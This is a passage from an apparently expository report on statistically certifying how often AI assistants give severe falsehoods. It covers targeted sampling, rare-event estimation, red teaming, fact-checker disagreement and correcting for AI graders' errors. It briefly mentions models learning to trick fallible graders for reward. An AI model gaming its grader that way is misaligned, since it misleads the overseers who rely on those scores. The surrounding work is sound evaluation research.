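Oversampling marked traffic is still a good way to collect severe falsehoods for the developer to study and to estimate how many that traffic contains. But a certifier who wants an upper limit on severe falsehoods in all traffic needs a broad sample.

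### Experiments with choosing what to check

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied weighted sampling to image classifiers. The aim was to estimate a classifier's average loss, a measure of its error, on a pool of test images while labelling as few of them as possible. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicted the loss on each unlabelled image. The method then picked images at random, favouring those with a high predicted loss, and weighted the results to remove the bias this introduced. If the predictions were perfect, labelling a single image would give the exact average.

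Real surrogates did less well but still reduced the number of labels needed. For the same precision, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two standard image sets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100.

The savings depended on the choice of surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used a classifier's own uncertainty to choose the images, the results for one classifier were worse than with random sampling. A classifier can be confidently wrong, and it then predicts a low loss for the images that matter most. A random forest, a simpler type of model, made the best surrogate for that classifier, apparently because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. An auditor should likewise not let the assistant under test decide which of its own answers look risky. Kossen and colleagues also gave every image a minimum chance of selection,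 which limits the damage when the surrogate is wrong.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested the idea on language models with error rates well below 1%. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Errors were heavily concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

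The method starts with a random sample, identifies which values appear in the failures, and shifts the sampling towards those values over ten rounds. It then mixes some of the original distribution back in. If a tenth of the final mixture comes from the original distribution, no importance weight can exceed 10.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this method cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 when a failure meant that the majority of 16 answers was wrong. When the majority was taken over four answers instead, the method needed almost as many runs as plain sampling. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to target. Users normally see one answer, so the smaller savings are probably more relevant to an audit. The method also saved essentially no runs on a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time, where the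 errors were more spread out.

A computer can mark maths answers with almost no human effort, but checking facts takes people's time. The method used ten rounds of at least 500 problems each to work out where to look for errors. If each factual answer took half an hour to check, those rounds would take at least 2,500 hours before the auditor had drawn a final sample. An AI grader could do these checks, since mistakes in choosing where to look don't bias the estimate as long as the selection probabilities are known and the final labels are right.

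### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities far too small for an auditor to measure by direct sampling. They used three very small models and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of English words, and estimated how often each model would choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They established the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

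Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then weighted the results. Extrapolating from the model's internal activations, without finding any failures, did less well, although the best version of this method still clearly beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for zeros with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in a real audit. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Their own method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tended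 to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A certifier is closer to the second case, because an underestimate can lead to a false certification.

These methods are hard to apply to falsehood audits. A false claim can be worded in many ways, so it can't be reduced to a single token. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input, which researchers can calculate for random strings of words but not for a particular question a user might type about a rash. An auditor who samples from a log avoids this problem because she sets the selection probabilities herself, but she can select only questions that someone has already asked.

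*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) deals with the missing probabilities by inventing a population of prompts, which a formula assembles from another model's vocabulary. The method approaches the rare event in stages: it might run 200 prompts, keep the 10% that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. Four such stages would reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000.

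Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. The results varied substantially with the invented population, and they say the results should not be read as rates in real use. The staged approach also needs a way to measure how close an answer is to failure. Length works for extremely long answers, but it is hard to say what would make one correct dose closer to a wrong dose than another correct dose is.

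*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would answer a given question harmfully. It alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original. This method could show that a medical question gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, but not how many people ask that question.

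Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the worst results in a small test:

1. For each test question, measure the probability *p* that the model gives the bad output.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
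4. Extend the line to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of questions.

They tested this on AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some forecasts were much further off, so the average miss was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

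A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to look for problems before a release. But even a factor-of-ten error is far too large for a certificate, because a forecast of 0.3% could mean a true rate of 3%. The experiments also assumed that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and most of them measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is much easier than judging whether an answer is true.

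### Why red-team finds give no rate

In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Suppose they make 500 attempts and get 40 severe falsehoods. Their success rate is 8%, but users might meet such falsehoods once in 100 responses or once in a million. To convert the 8% into a rate for users, an auditor would need to know, for each question, how often users ask it and how likely the testers were to try it. Testers who think up their own questions can't say how likely they were to try each one.

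Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can yield a probability estimate if these ratios can be calculated. An automated search could be designed to record them, but a record of successful attacks alone isn't enough to produce an estimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds that a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. Hiring better testers can raise the rate even if the model stays the same.

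Selecting difficult prompts can even mislead auditors about whether a new model is better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation, which starts from a random sample of past traffic, with predictions based on real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, predictions from the difficult prompts were right about whether the rate rose or fell 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation.

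Red teaming is much better at proving that a failure exists. "What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove" calculates that a reproduced finding with a 1% chance of being a false alarm multiplies by 100 the odds that the model is capable of the failure. Random sampling can easily miss such a failure. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

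An auditor can define a new stratum around an error that red-team testers find. Suppose they discover that an assistant often gives the wrong dose when a parent states a child's weight in pounds. The auditor can search the logs for all such conversations and check a random sample. If these conversations make up 0.02% of traffic and 60 of 300 sampled answers are dangerously wrong, this fault accounts for about 4 severe falsehoods per 100,000 responses. She can report this as a rate because she knows how the answers were selected, but it covers only the fault that the testers found.

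## Human fact-checking and its disagreements

All the sampling plans above assume that someone can correctly judge whether a sampled response contains a material falsehood. Professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree on that judgment. When falsehoods are rare, a small share of wrong verdicts can decide whether an assistant passes the audit.

### One response, step by step

A tenant in Glasgow asks what she can do about a landlord who hasn't protected her deposit. The assistant replies:

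> Deposit protection is a sensible system that began in 2007. Your landlord has 30 days to put the money in a scheme. If he misses the deadline, a court can order him to pay you up to three times the deposit.

The checkers then work through six steps:

1. **Split the response into claims.** There are five here: the system is sensible, it began in 2007, the landlord has 30 days, a court can order a payment, and the payment can be up to three times the deposit.
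2. **Restore missing context.** "The landlord has 30 days" becomes "a landlord in Scotland has 30 days".
3. **Drop what nobody can check.** "Sensible" is an opinion.
4. **Search for evidence.** A checker finds the Scottish regulations and saves a dated copy, since the rules may change later.
5. **Label each claim.** The Scottish deadline is 30 *working* days, about six weeks, so the 30-day claim is false. The year is also false, because the Scottish schemes opened in 2012. The figure of three times the deposit is right.
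6. **Adjudicate.** In Scotland a tribunal makes the order, and two checkers disagree about whether "a court" is therefore false. A senior checker decides that it is close enough. She also rules that the wrong year is immaterial but the wrong deadline is material, because the tenant might start a case almost two weeks too early.

The response counts as one failure, but that result depends on the second step. A checker who never saw the word "Glasgow" could have marked every claim true, because in England the deadline is 30 days and the schemes began in 2007.

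Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact annotated several chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They found that some models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) suggests testing for missing context by checking a claim with and without the context and seeing whether the verdict changes. Human checkers can avoid most of this problem by reading the whole conversation with the claim highlighted.

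### FActScore and the effect of splitting

Much of this procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked three systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. People then corrected the result, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

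Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test compared each fact in the biographies with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The average biography had 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system that wrote it, and cost about $4 to check. Two people checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

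A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but their scores show how much a labelling rule can matter. The figures imply that irrelevant facts were counted against the system. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question, and excluding those facts would raise its score to about 85%.

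The way a text is split into claims also affects its score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies by 12 models and used an automatic checker throughout. The methods produced between 20 and 44 claims per biography. Depending on the method, the average score ranged from 24% to 35%, and GPT-4's score ranged from 36% to 56%.

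Most of that spread came from one method based on grammatical parsing, which sometimes produced claims that were not in the text, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Without that method, the average score stayed between 33% and 35%, and GPT-4's score stayed between 51% and 56%.

Restoring context to claims, for example by replacing "he" with "Liam Neeson", had a larger effect. In *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), it raised the average score of the same texts from 33% to 46%. The higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, because rewriting can copy one true detail into many claims, and the checker then confirms that detail repeatedly.

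Researchers haven't settled how finely to split text into claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that can't be divided further, but notes that this definition has long been contentious. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then further, down to "California exists".

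If checkers stop early, one wrong detail can make a long and mostly correct claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each qualifier, such as a date or place, separately from the core claim, so that a claim with the wrong year can still get partial credit. Its scores still differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average.

The example certificate avoids most of these difficulties because it counts failed responses, not claims. But checkers can't catch a false claim that is lost when a response is split into claims.

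Metropolitansky and Larson compared four automatic methods for extracting claims from text, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The method that extracted the fewest claims, 7,420, captured 56% of the checkable information. The one that extracted the most, 27,717, captured 92%, but 11% of its claims didn't follow from the text. Their own method, Claimify, captured 88%, and 1% of its claims didn't follow. If a method extracts 88% of the false claims and a checker catches 90% of those, the audit catches about 79% of the false claims.

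Claimify also discards any sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve. A certifier who used it should count those sentences as unresolved, or a model could escape scrutiny by writing vaguely.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two checkers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Chloe Lim, a political scientist then at Stanford, used it to compare two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had rated only about one statement in ten. On those, kappa was 0.52, according to the abstract of her working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim,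 2018), reports that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

A later comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found far more agreement. It matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, and found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in rating. Before that adjustment, 521 (70%) had identical ratings, according to Crowley (2023), who works for PolitiFact.

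The two results are compatible. Basic kappa counts "Mostly False" and "False" as a full disagreement, while the adjustment for minor differences does not. The claims probably differed too, since Snopes specialises in popular rumours, which may be easier to settle than a politician's use of statistics. One outlet could also have read the other's verdict before reaching its own.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed moderately on how deceptive Donald Trump's statements were and almost completely on whether they were false.

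Specialists also struggle with intermediate categories. In a 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 115 pathologists each examined slides from 60 breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, which lies between benign tissue and cancer. Reading slides differs from checking a chatbot's medical advice, but a certifier who hires experts may still find that they disagree.

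Checkers still disagree about borderline responses when a yes-or-no label replaces a five-point scale. Those who would have differed over "Half True" and "Mostly False" will now differ over whether the response passes. Practice can help annotators agree. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which sentences contained a factual claim, agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.44 in the first practice round. It reached 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

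Percentage agreement is a poor measure when falsehoods are rare. Two checkers who each flag 1% of responses at random will agree 98% of the time, with a kappa of zero. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that two AI models used as annotators agreed on 97.6% of labels for one category, but kappa was zero because almost all the labels were "no".

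FActScore's agreement rates of 88% to 96% are more informative, because many of the claims it tested were unsupported. If two checkers disagreed on 4% of responses in an audit where 0.5% of responses were actually false, their disagreements would outnumber the falsehoods by eight to one. A certifier should therefore publish how many responses both checkers flagged and how many only one flagged.

### Mistakes, missing evidence and real disputes

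Min and colleagues also examined why their checkers disagreed.

| Reason | Share of disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A checker made a mistake | 21% | The fact that a cricketer bats left-handed was on a different Wikipedia page |
| Two people had similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| Wikipedia was inconsistent | 5% | Two different start dates for an ambassador |
| The verdict was debatable | about 70% | Whether an actor who produced one music video is "a producer" |

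More careful work can fix the mistakes, including the confused names. A second checker will often notice them, and so will the first checker after a night's sleep.

When checkers can't find evidence for a claim, they need better sources. FActScore labels a fact "not supported" if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, even though it may be true. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts about lesser-known people and found support for 3 of them elsewhere on the web. One was the title of a woman's memoir, which they found on Google Books. An audit that relied on Wikipedia alone would have counted those three as falsehoods. A checker who finds no evidence either way should label the claim unresolved.

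Fact-checkers may disagree about whether producing one music video makes someone a producer, and extra time and better sources won't settle the question. The certifier can write a rule for such cases before the audit, for example that a job title is true if the person has done the job professionally at least once. Other disputes, such as those between economists over minimum wages, will remain however good the rules are.

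### Why small labelling errors swamp a low rate

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of real falsehoods he flags, and his *false-alarm rate* is the share of true statements he wrongly flags. Applied to whole responses with true rate *p*, they give:

> reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The table shows the result for checkers who catch 90% of bad responses and wrongly condemn 1% of good ones.

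| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged responses that are really bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.7% | 97% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 31% |

At a true rate of 30%, the reported rate is slightly too low. At 0.5%, it is almost three times the true rate, because there are 199 good responses for every bad one and checkers can wrongly flag any of them. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass the 1,941-check audit 82% of the time if the labels were correct, but with these checkers it passes less than once in 1,000 attempts. Even an assistant that never stated a falsehood would have a reported rate of 1% and pass only 5% of the time.

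A false-alarm rate of 1% per response is also hard to achieve. If each response has 20 claims and a checker wrongly marks one true claim in 1,000 as false, they will wrongly flag about 2% of entirely true responses, or fewer if some of the claims are immaterial.

When fact-checkers miss falsehoods, the measured rate falls below the true one, so even a very large audit can certify an assistant that is over the limit. Marking true statements as false raises the measured rate. The two kinds of error can cancel out, but the certifier can't count on that.

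### Second checkers and control items

The usual remedy is to have two people check each response without seeing each other's verdicts, and to send every response that either of them flags to an adjudicator. Suppose 5 of 1,000 responses are bad and the two checkers have the error rates in the table. If their errors are independent, between them they flag 99% of the bad responses and about 20 good ones, so the adjudicator receives about 25 cases. If she upholds 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the mistaken ones, the reported rate is 0.57%, close to the true 0.5%.

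Using two checkers roughly doubles the work, to about 1,940 hours for the 1,941-check audit. Two checkers catch about 99% of bad responses only if their mistakes are unrelated. If half of each checker's misses come from popular misconceptions that would fool anyone, two checkers catch about 95%, and a third adds almost nothing. The adjudicator can't correct these misses because she doesn't see responses that both checkers approved.

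The certifier can measure the checkers' accuracy by mixing in *control items*, responses whose correct verdict she already knows. She can also repeat the same control items every month to detect changes in the checkers' standards. Poynter (2017) calls rating claims "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warns that editors' judgement may gradually shift.

Small sets of control items give only rough estimates of a checker's accuracy. A checker who catches 45 of 50 planted falsehoods has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. Showing that the checker's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 good responses with no false alarms, which is more than the 1,941 checks in the audit. Planted falsehoods may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Real errors from earlier audits make better controls, although they include only errors that someone found.

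### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each checker's error rates when nobody knows the correct verdicts. Theirs is a *latent-class model*, which treats the true label of each response as a hidden quantity. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a provisional verdict for each response, such as the majority vote.
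2. Estimate each checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from those verdicts.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each response is bad, giving more weight to reliable checkers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

With the error rates above and a true rate of 0.5%, a response that one checker flags and the other approves has a 4% chance of being bad. If both flag it, the chance is 98%.

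The standard model assumes that checkers make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed. Checkers who search the same websites will often violate this assumption. If an outdated web page leads two checkers to flag one good response in 1,000, the chance that a response flagged by both is really bad falls from 98% to about 79%, but the model's estimate stays at 98%. When every checker believes the same misconception, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence that the claim is true.

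Agreement data can't easily show whether checkers' errors are independent, as the statistical model assumes. Two checkers produce four combinations of verdicts, which supply three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the true falsehood rate and two error rates for each checker. Three checkers supply seven proportions for seven unknowns, so a solution may exist, but no information is left to test the assumption. Estimation is harder when falsehoods are rare. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,941 responses contain only about ten false ones from which to estimate each checker's sensitivity. The model is useful for finding unreliable checkers, but a certificate shouldn't depend on it alone.

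### Disputed verdicts and the right of reply

When the adjudicator can't settle a dispute, the certifier can calculate the result both ways. Suppose the 1,941-check audit finds 8 responses that are clearly bad and 9 still in dispute. If all the disputed responses are good, the upper bound is 0.74% and the assistant passes. If all are bad, the total is 17 bad responses, the upper bound is 1.31%, and the assistant fails. Under the strict rule for unresolved responses, the certifier refuses the certificate, but she can publish both figures to show readers how much the disputes affect the result. The range doesn't account for bad responses that every checker approved, because both calculations count them as good.

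The developer should also be able to reply before the verdicts become final, because it has the strongest motive to find evidence the checkers overlooked and may know of a source they don't. The developer should see each flagged response with the evidence against it and answer in writing. An adjudicator whom the developer doesn't pay should then decide.

Appeals can remove many false alarms, but they make the audit one-sided because no developer will appeal against a mistaken approval. In the example with a true rate of 0.5%, successful appeals against every false alarm would lower the reported rate from 1.4% to 0.45%, slightly below the true rate. If the checkers catch only 60% of bad responses, the remaining error is much larger and always favours the developer.

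The certifier can compensate with a stricter limit. If she knows her checkers catch at least 90% of bad responses, she should require a reported rate below 0.9%, which takes 332 clean checks instead of 299. If she knows only that they catch at least 60%, the limit drops to 0.6% and she needs at least 498 clean checks.

She can also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved responses for falsehoods the checkers missed. If 1.5% of all responses contain falsehoods and the checkers miss 40% of those, a thorough second look at 500 approved responses has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% contain falsehoods and the checkers miss 10% of those, the same search will usually find nothing.

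## AI graders and how to correct for their errors

People need about 250 hours to recheck 500 approved responses. An AI grader can do it for less than $250, so an auditor can afford to have one label a very large sample, but she then has to correct for the grader's mistakes.

### How a grader with web search works

For tests on open-ended questions, OpenAI used its o3 model as a grader of GPT-5's answers:

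1. One instance of o3 reads a response and lists every factual claim that bears on the question.
2. A program groups the claims into batches of ten.
3. Another instance receives each batch with the original question and the full response, so that it can see the context.
4. That instance searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

An audit for the example certificate would need a fifth step, in which the grader decides whether each false claim is material.

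Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, an influential earlier grader, in 2024. SAFE splits a response into single facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and drops the irrelevant ones. It then runs five Google searches per fact by default and compares the fact with the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAFE with the automatic version of FActScore and with the paper's own grader, BAFE, on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full access to the internet had checked each fact.

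| Grader | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per fact | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

BAFE did better than SAFE with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues think that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and that short excerpts from web pages can mislead a grader because they lack context.

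Even a grader with 89% agreement provides little information about a falsehood rate near 1%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a grader with 75% agreement can overestimate or underestimate the rate by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the true rate.

OpenAI reported that the grader it used on ChatGPT traffic agreed with people on 75% of the claims they checked. The grader flagged 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If the claims that people checked were typical of that model, at most 4.5% of them were claims that the grader flagged and people accepted. The rest of the 25% disagreement, at least 20.5% of claims, must be claims that the grader passed and people found wrong. If the people were right, the model's true error rate was at least 20.5%.

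However, when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it favoured the grader. The most likely explanation is that the checked claims included far more flagged claims than usual. If so, the 75% can't be applied to ordinary claims. A certifier needs the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, measured separately on responses like those in the audit.

### Mistakes that graders have in common

Graders may be least accurate on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models as checkers on 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Professional annotators labelled the claims for about $7.50 each. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. They also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage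 in a long source or among several sources. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so an overall score hides much of the weakness. Since a wrong direct answer is more likely to be material, the certifier should measure the grader's sensitivity on material falsehoods.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models with web search and reasoning on about 6,100 claims and concluded that they still needed selected summaries of fact-checking articles to be reliable. Newer models may do better.

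A grader can also make the same mistake as the assistant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers graded models' answers to benchmark questions against the answers of another model, the judge. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A grader that reads sources may share fewer errors with the assistant, but both could still rely on the same outdated web page.

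Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models pick the better of two responses and found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grader built specially for such decisions.

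Adding more graders has the same limitation. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation *c*, the number of independent graders they are worth is:

> k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. These experiments mostly didn't involve looking up facts, so the correlations in a falsehood audit may differ.

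Training a model with a grader can make the grader less sensitive to that model's errors. OpenAI warns that models may learn to trick fallible graders because doing so earns a reward, but the problem can also arise without trickery. Suppose 2% of an assistant's responses contain a material falsehood and the grader catches 90% of them. Training with that grader then eliminates three quarters of the falsehoods it catches and none of those it misses. The true rate falls to 0.65%, but the grader now catches only 69% of the remaining falsehoods. An auditor who still assumes 90% would estimate a rate of 0.5%.

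The certifier should therefore keep her grader away from developers and measure its error rates again for every model she audits. The people who label responses for this measurement shouldn't see the grader's verdicts first, because labellers who defer to them make the grader look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling. *CANDY* (2025) found that people checked claims most accurately with help from both GPT-4o and web retrieval, which is a reason to give checkers such tools in ordinary work, when they aren't calibrating a grader.

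### Working back from the reported rate

Once the certifier has measured both error rates, she can estimate the true rate from the reported one. With *p* for the true rate, *s* for the grader's sensitivity and *f* for its false-alarm rate, the earlier formula for human checkers becomes:

> reported rate = f + (s − f) × p

Solving for *p* gives:

> p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Recent papers on AI graders, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), use the same formula. The formula becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

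When falsehoods are rare, even a good grader can greatly overstate their rate. If an assistant states falsehoods in 0.5% of its responses, and the grader catches 90% of those responses and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 0.45% + 1.99%, or about 2.4%, of all responses. That is nearly five times the true rate. The formula recovers the 0.5% if the auditor knows both error rates exactly.

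In practice, she has to estimate them. Suppose she measures the false-alarm rate on 500 responses that people have judged true. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the rate she is trying to measure. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on the number of false alarms among those 500, assuming she knows the sensitivity.

| False alarms in 500 true responses | Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected falsehood rate |
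|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 2.8% | −0.4% |

Any of these counts could easily occur by chance. The same assistant, with the same verdicts from the same grader, could appear to be over the limit or to have an impossible negative rate.

Published corrections have failed in this way. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue of films fell below zero because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only three labels. A grader in *Catching One in Five* (2026) flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction of this kind can turn a reported rate of zero into a positive one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a false-alarm rate of 3.2% from 3 errors in 94 cases, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was lower than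 that. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 94 is about 0.7% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero in a certificate might therefore be the result of poor calibration rather than a truthful assistant.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the calibration labels between true and false responses to make the confidence interval as short as possible. In the example, about 99% of the labels should go to true responses, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimate as constraints. For example, assuming beforehand that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would narrow the interval, but the certificate would then depend on that assumption.

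Calibrating the grader can also take more work than doing without it. To give this assistant an 80% chance of passing a 1% limit, the auditor would need more than 6,000 responses that people had checked and found true, even if she knew the grader's sensitivity and let it label an unlimited number of responses. The direct audit takes 1,941 checks for the same chance of passing.

### A pass mark that allows for the grader's errors

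*Noisy but Valid* leaves the reported rate as it is and adjusts the pass mark. If *L* is the limit, an assistant exactly at the limit has an expected reported rate of *m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*L*. The paper sets the pass mark below *m* by a margin that covers three sources of uncertainty:

> pass mark = m − 1.645 × √[m(1 − m)/N + L²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

The first term under the root is the sampling error in the *N* responses that the grader labels. The other terms come from estimating the grader's sensitivity on *n*₁ bad responses and its false-alarm rate on *n*₀ good ones.

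With a 1% limit, 10,000 graded responses, and calibration on 100 bad responses and 500 good ones, *m* is 2.9% and the pass mark is 1.8%. An assistant that never stated a falsehood would still have a reported rate of about 2%, so it would usually fail.

The paper also derives when its test is more likely to pass a good assistant than human labels alone. With large samples, this requires:

> (s − f)² > [L²s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

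For the example grader, the left side is 0.77. With a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.5%, the right side is about 4.2, so the auditor would be better off discarding the grader's labels. At 90% sensitivity, the grader would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.2%.

The paper's main illustration uses a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded responses. At that limit, with a true rate of 12.5%, the right side is only 0.53, and the same grader is worth using. That result doesn't carry over to a 1% limit. If an assistant's true rate is 0.5%, 100 random responses would contain no bad ones 61% of the time, leaving none for estimating the grader's sensitivity.

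The guarantee also weakens when there are only a few bad responses to calibrate on. The paper's theorem limits the risk of false certification to 5% plus error terms that shrink as the calibration samples grow, and with so few responses, those terms could be large. The paper acknowledges that its bell-curve approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggests exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

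### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction doesn't need the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large sample that only the grader labels with a small one that both the grader and people label:

> estimate = (share flagged in the large sample) − (share flagged in the small sample − share that people find bad in the small sample)

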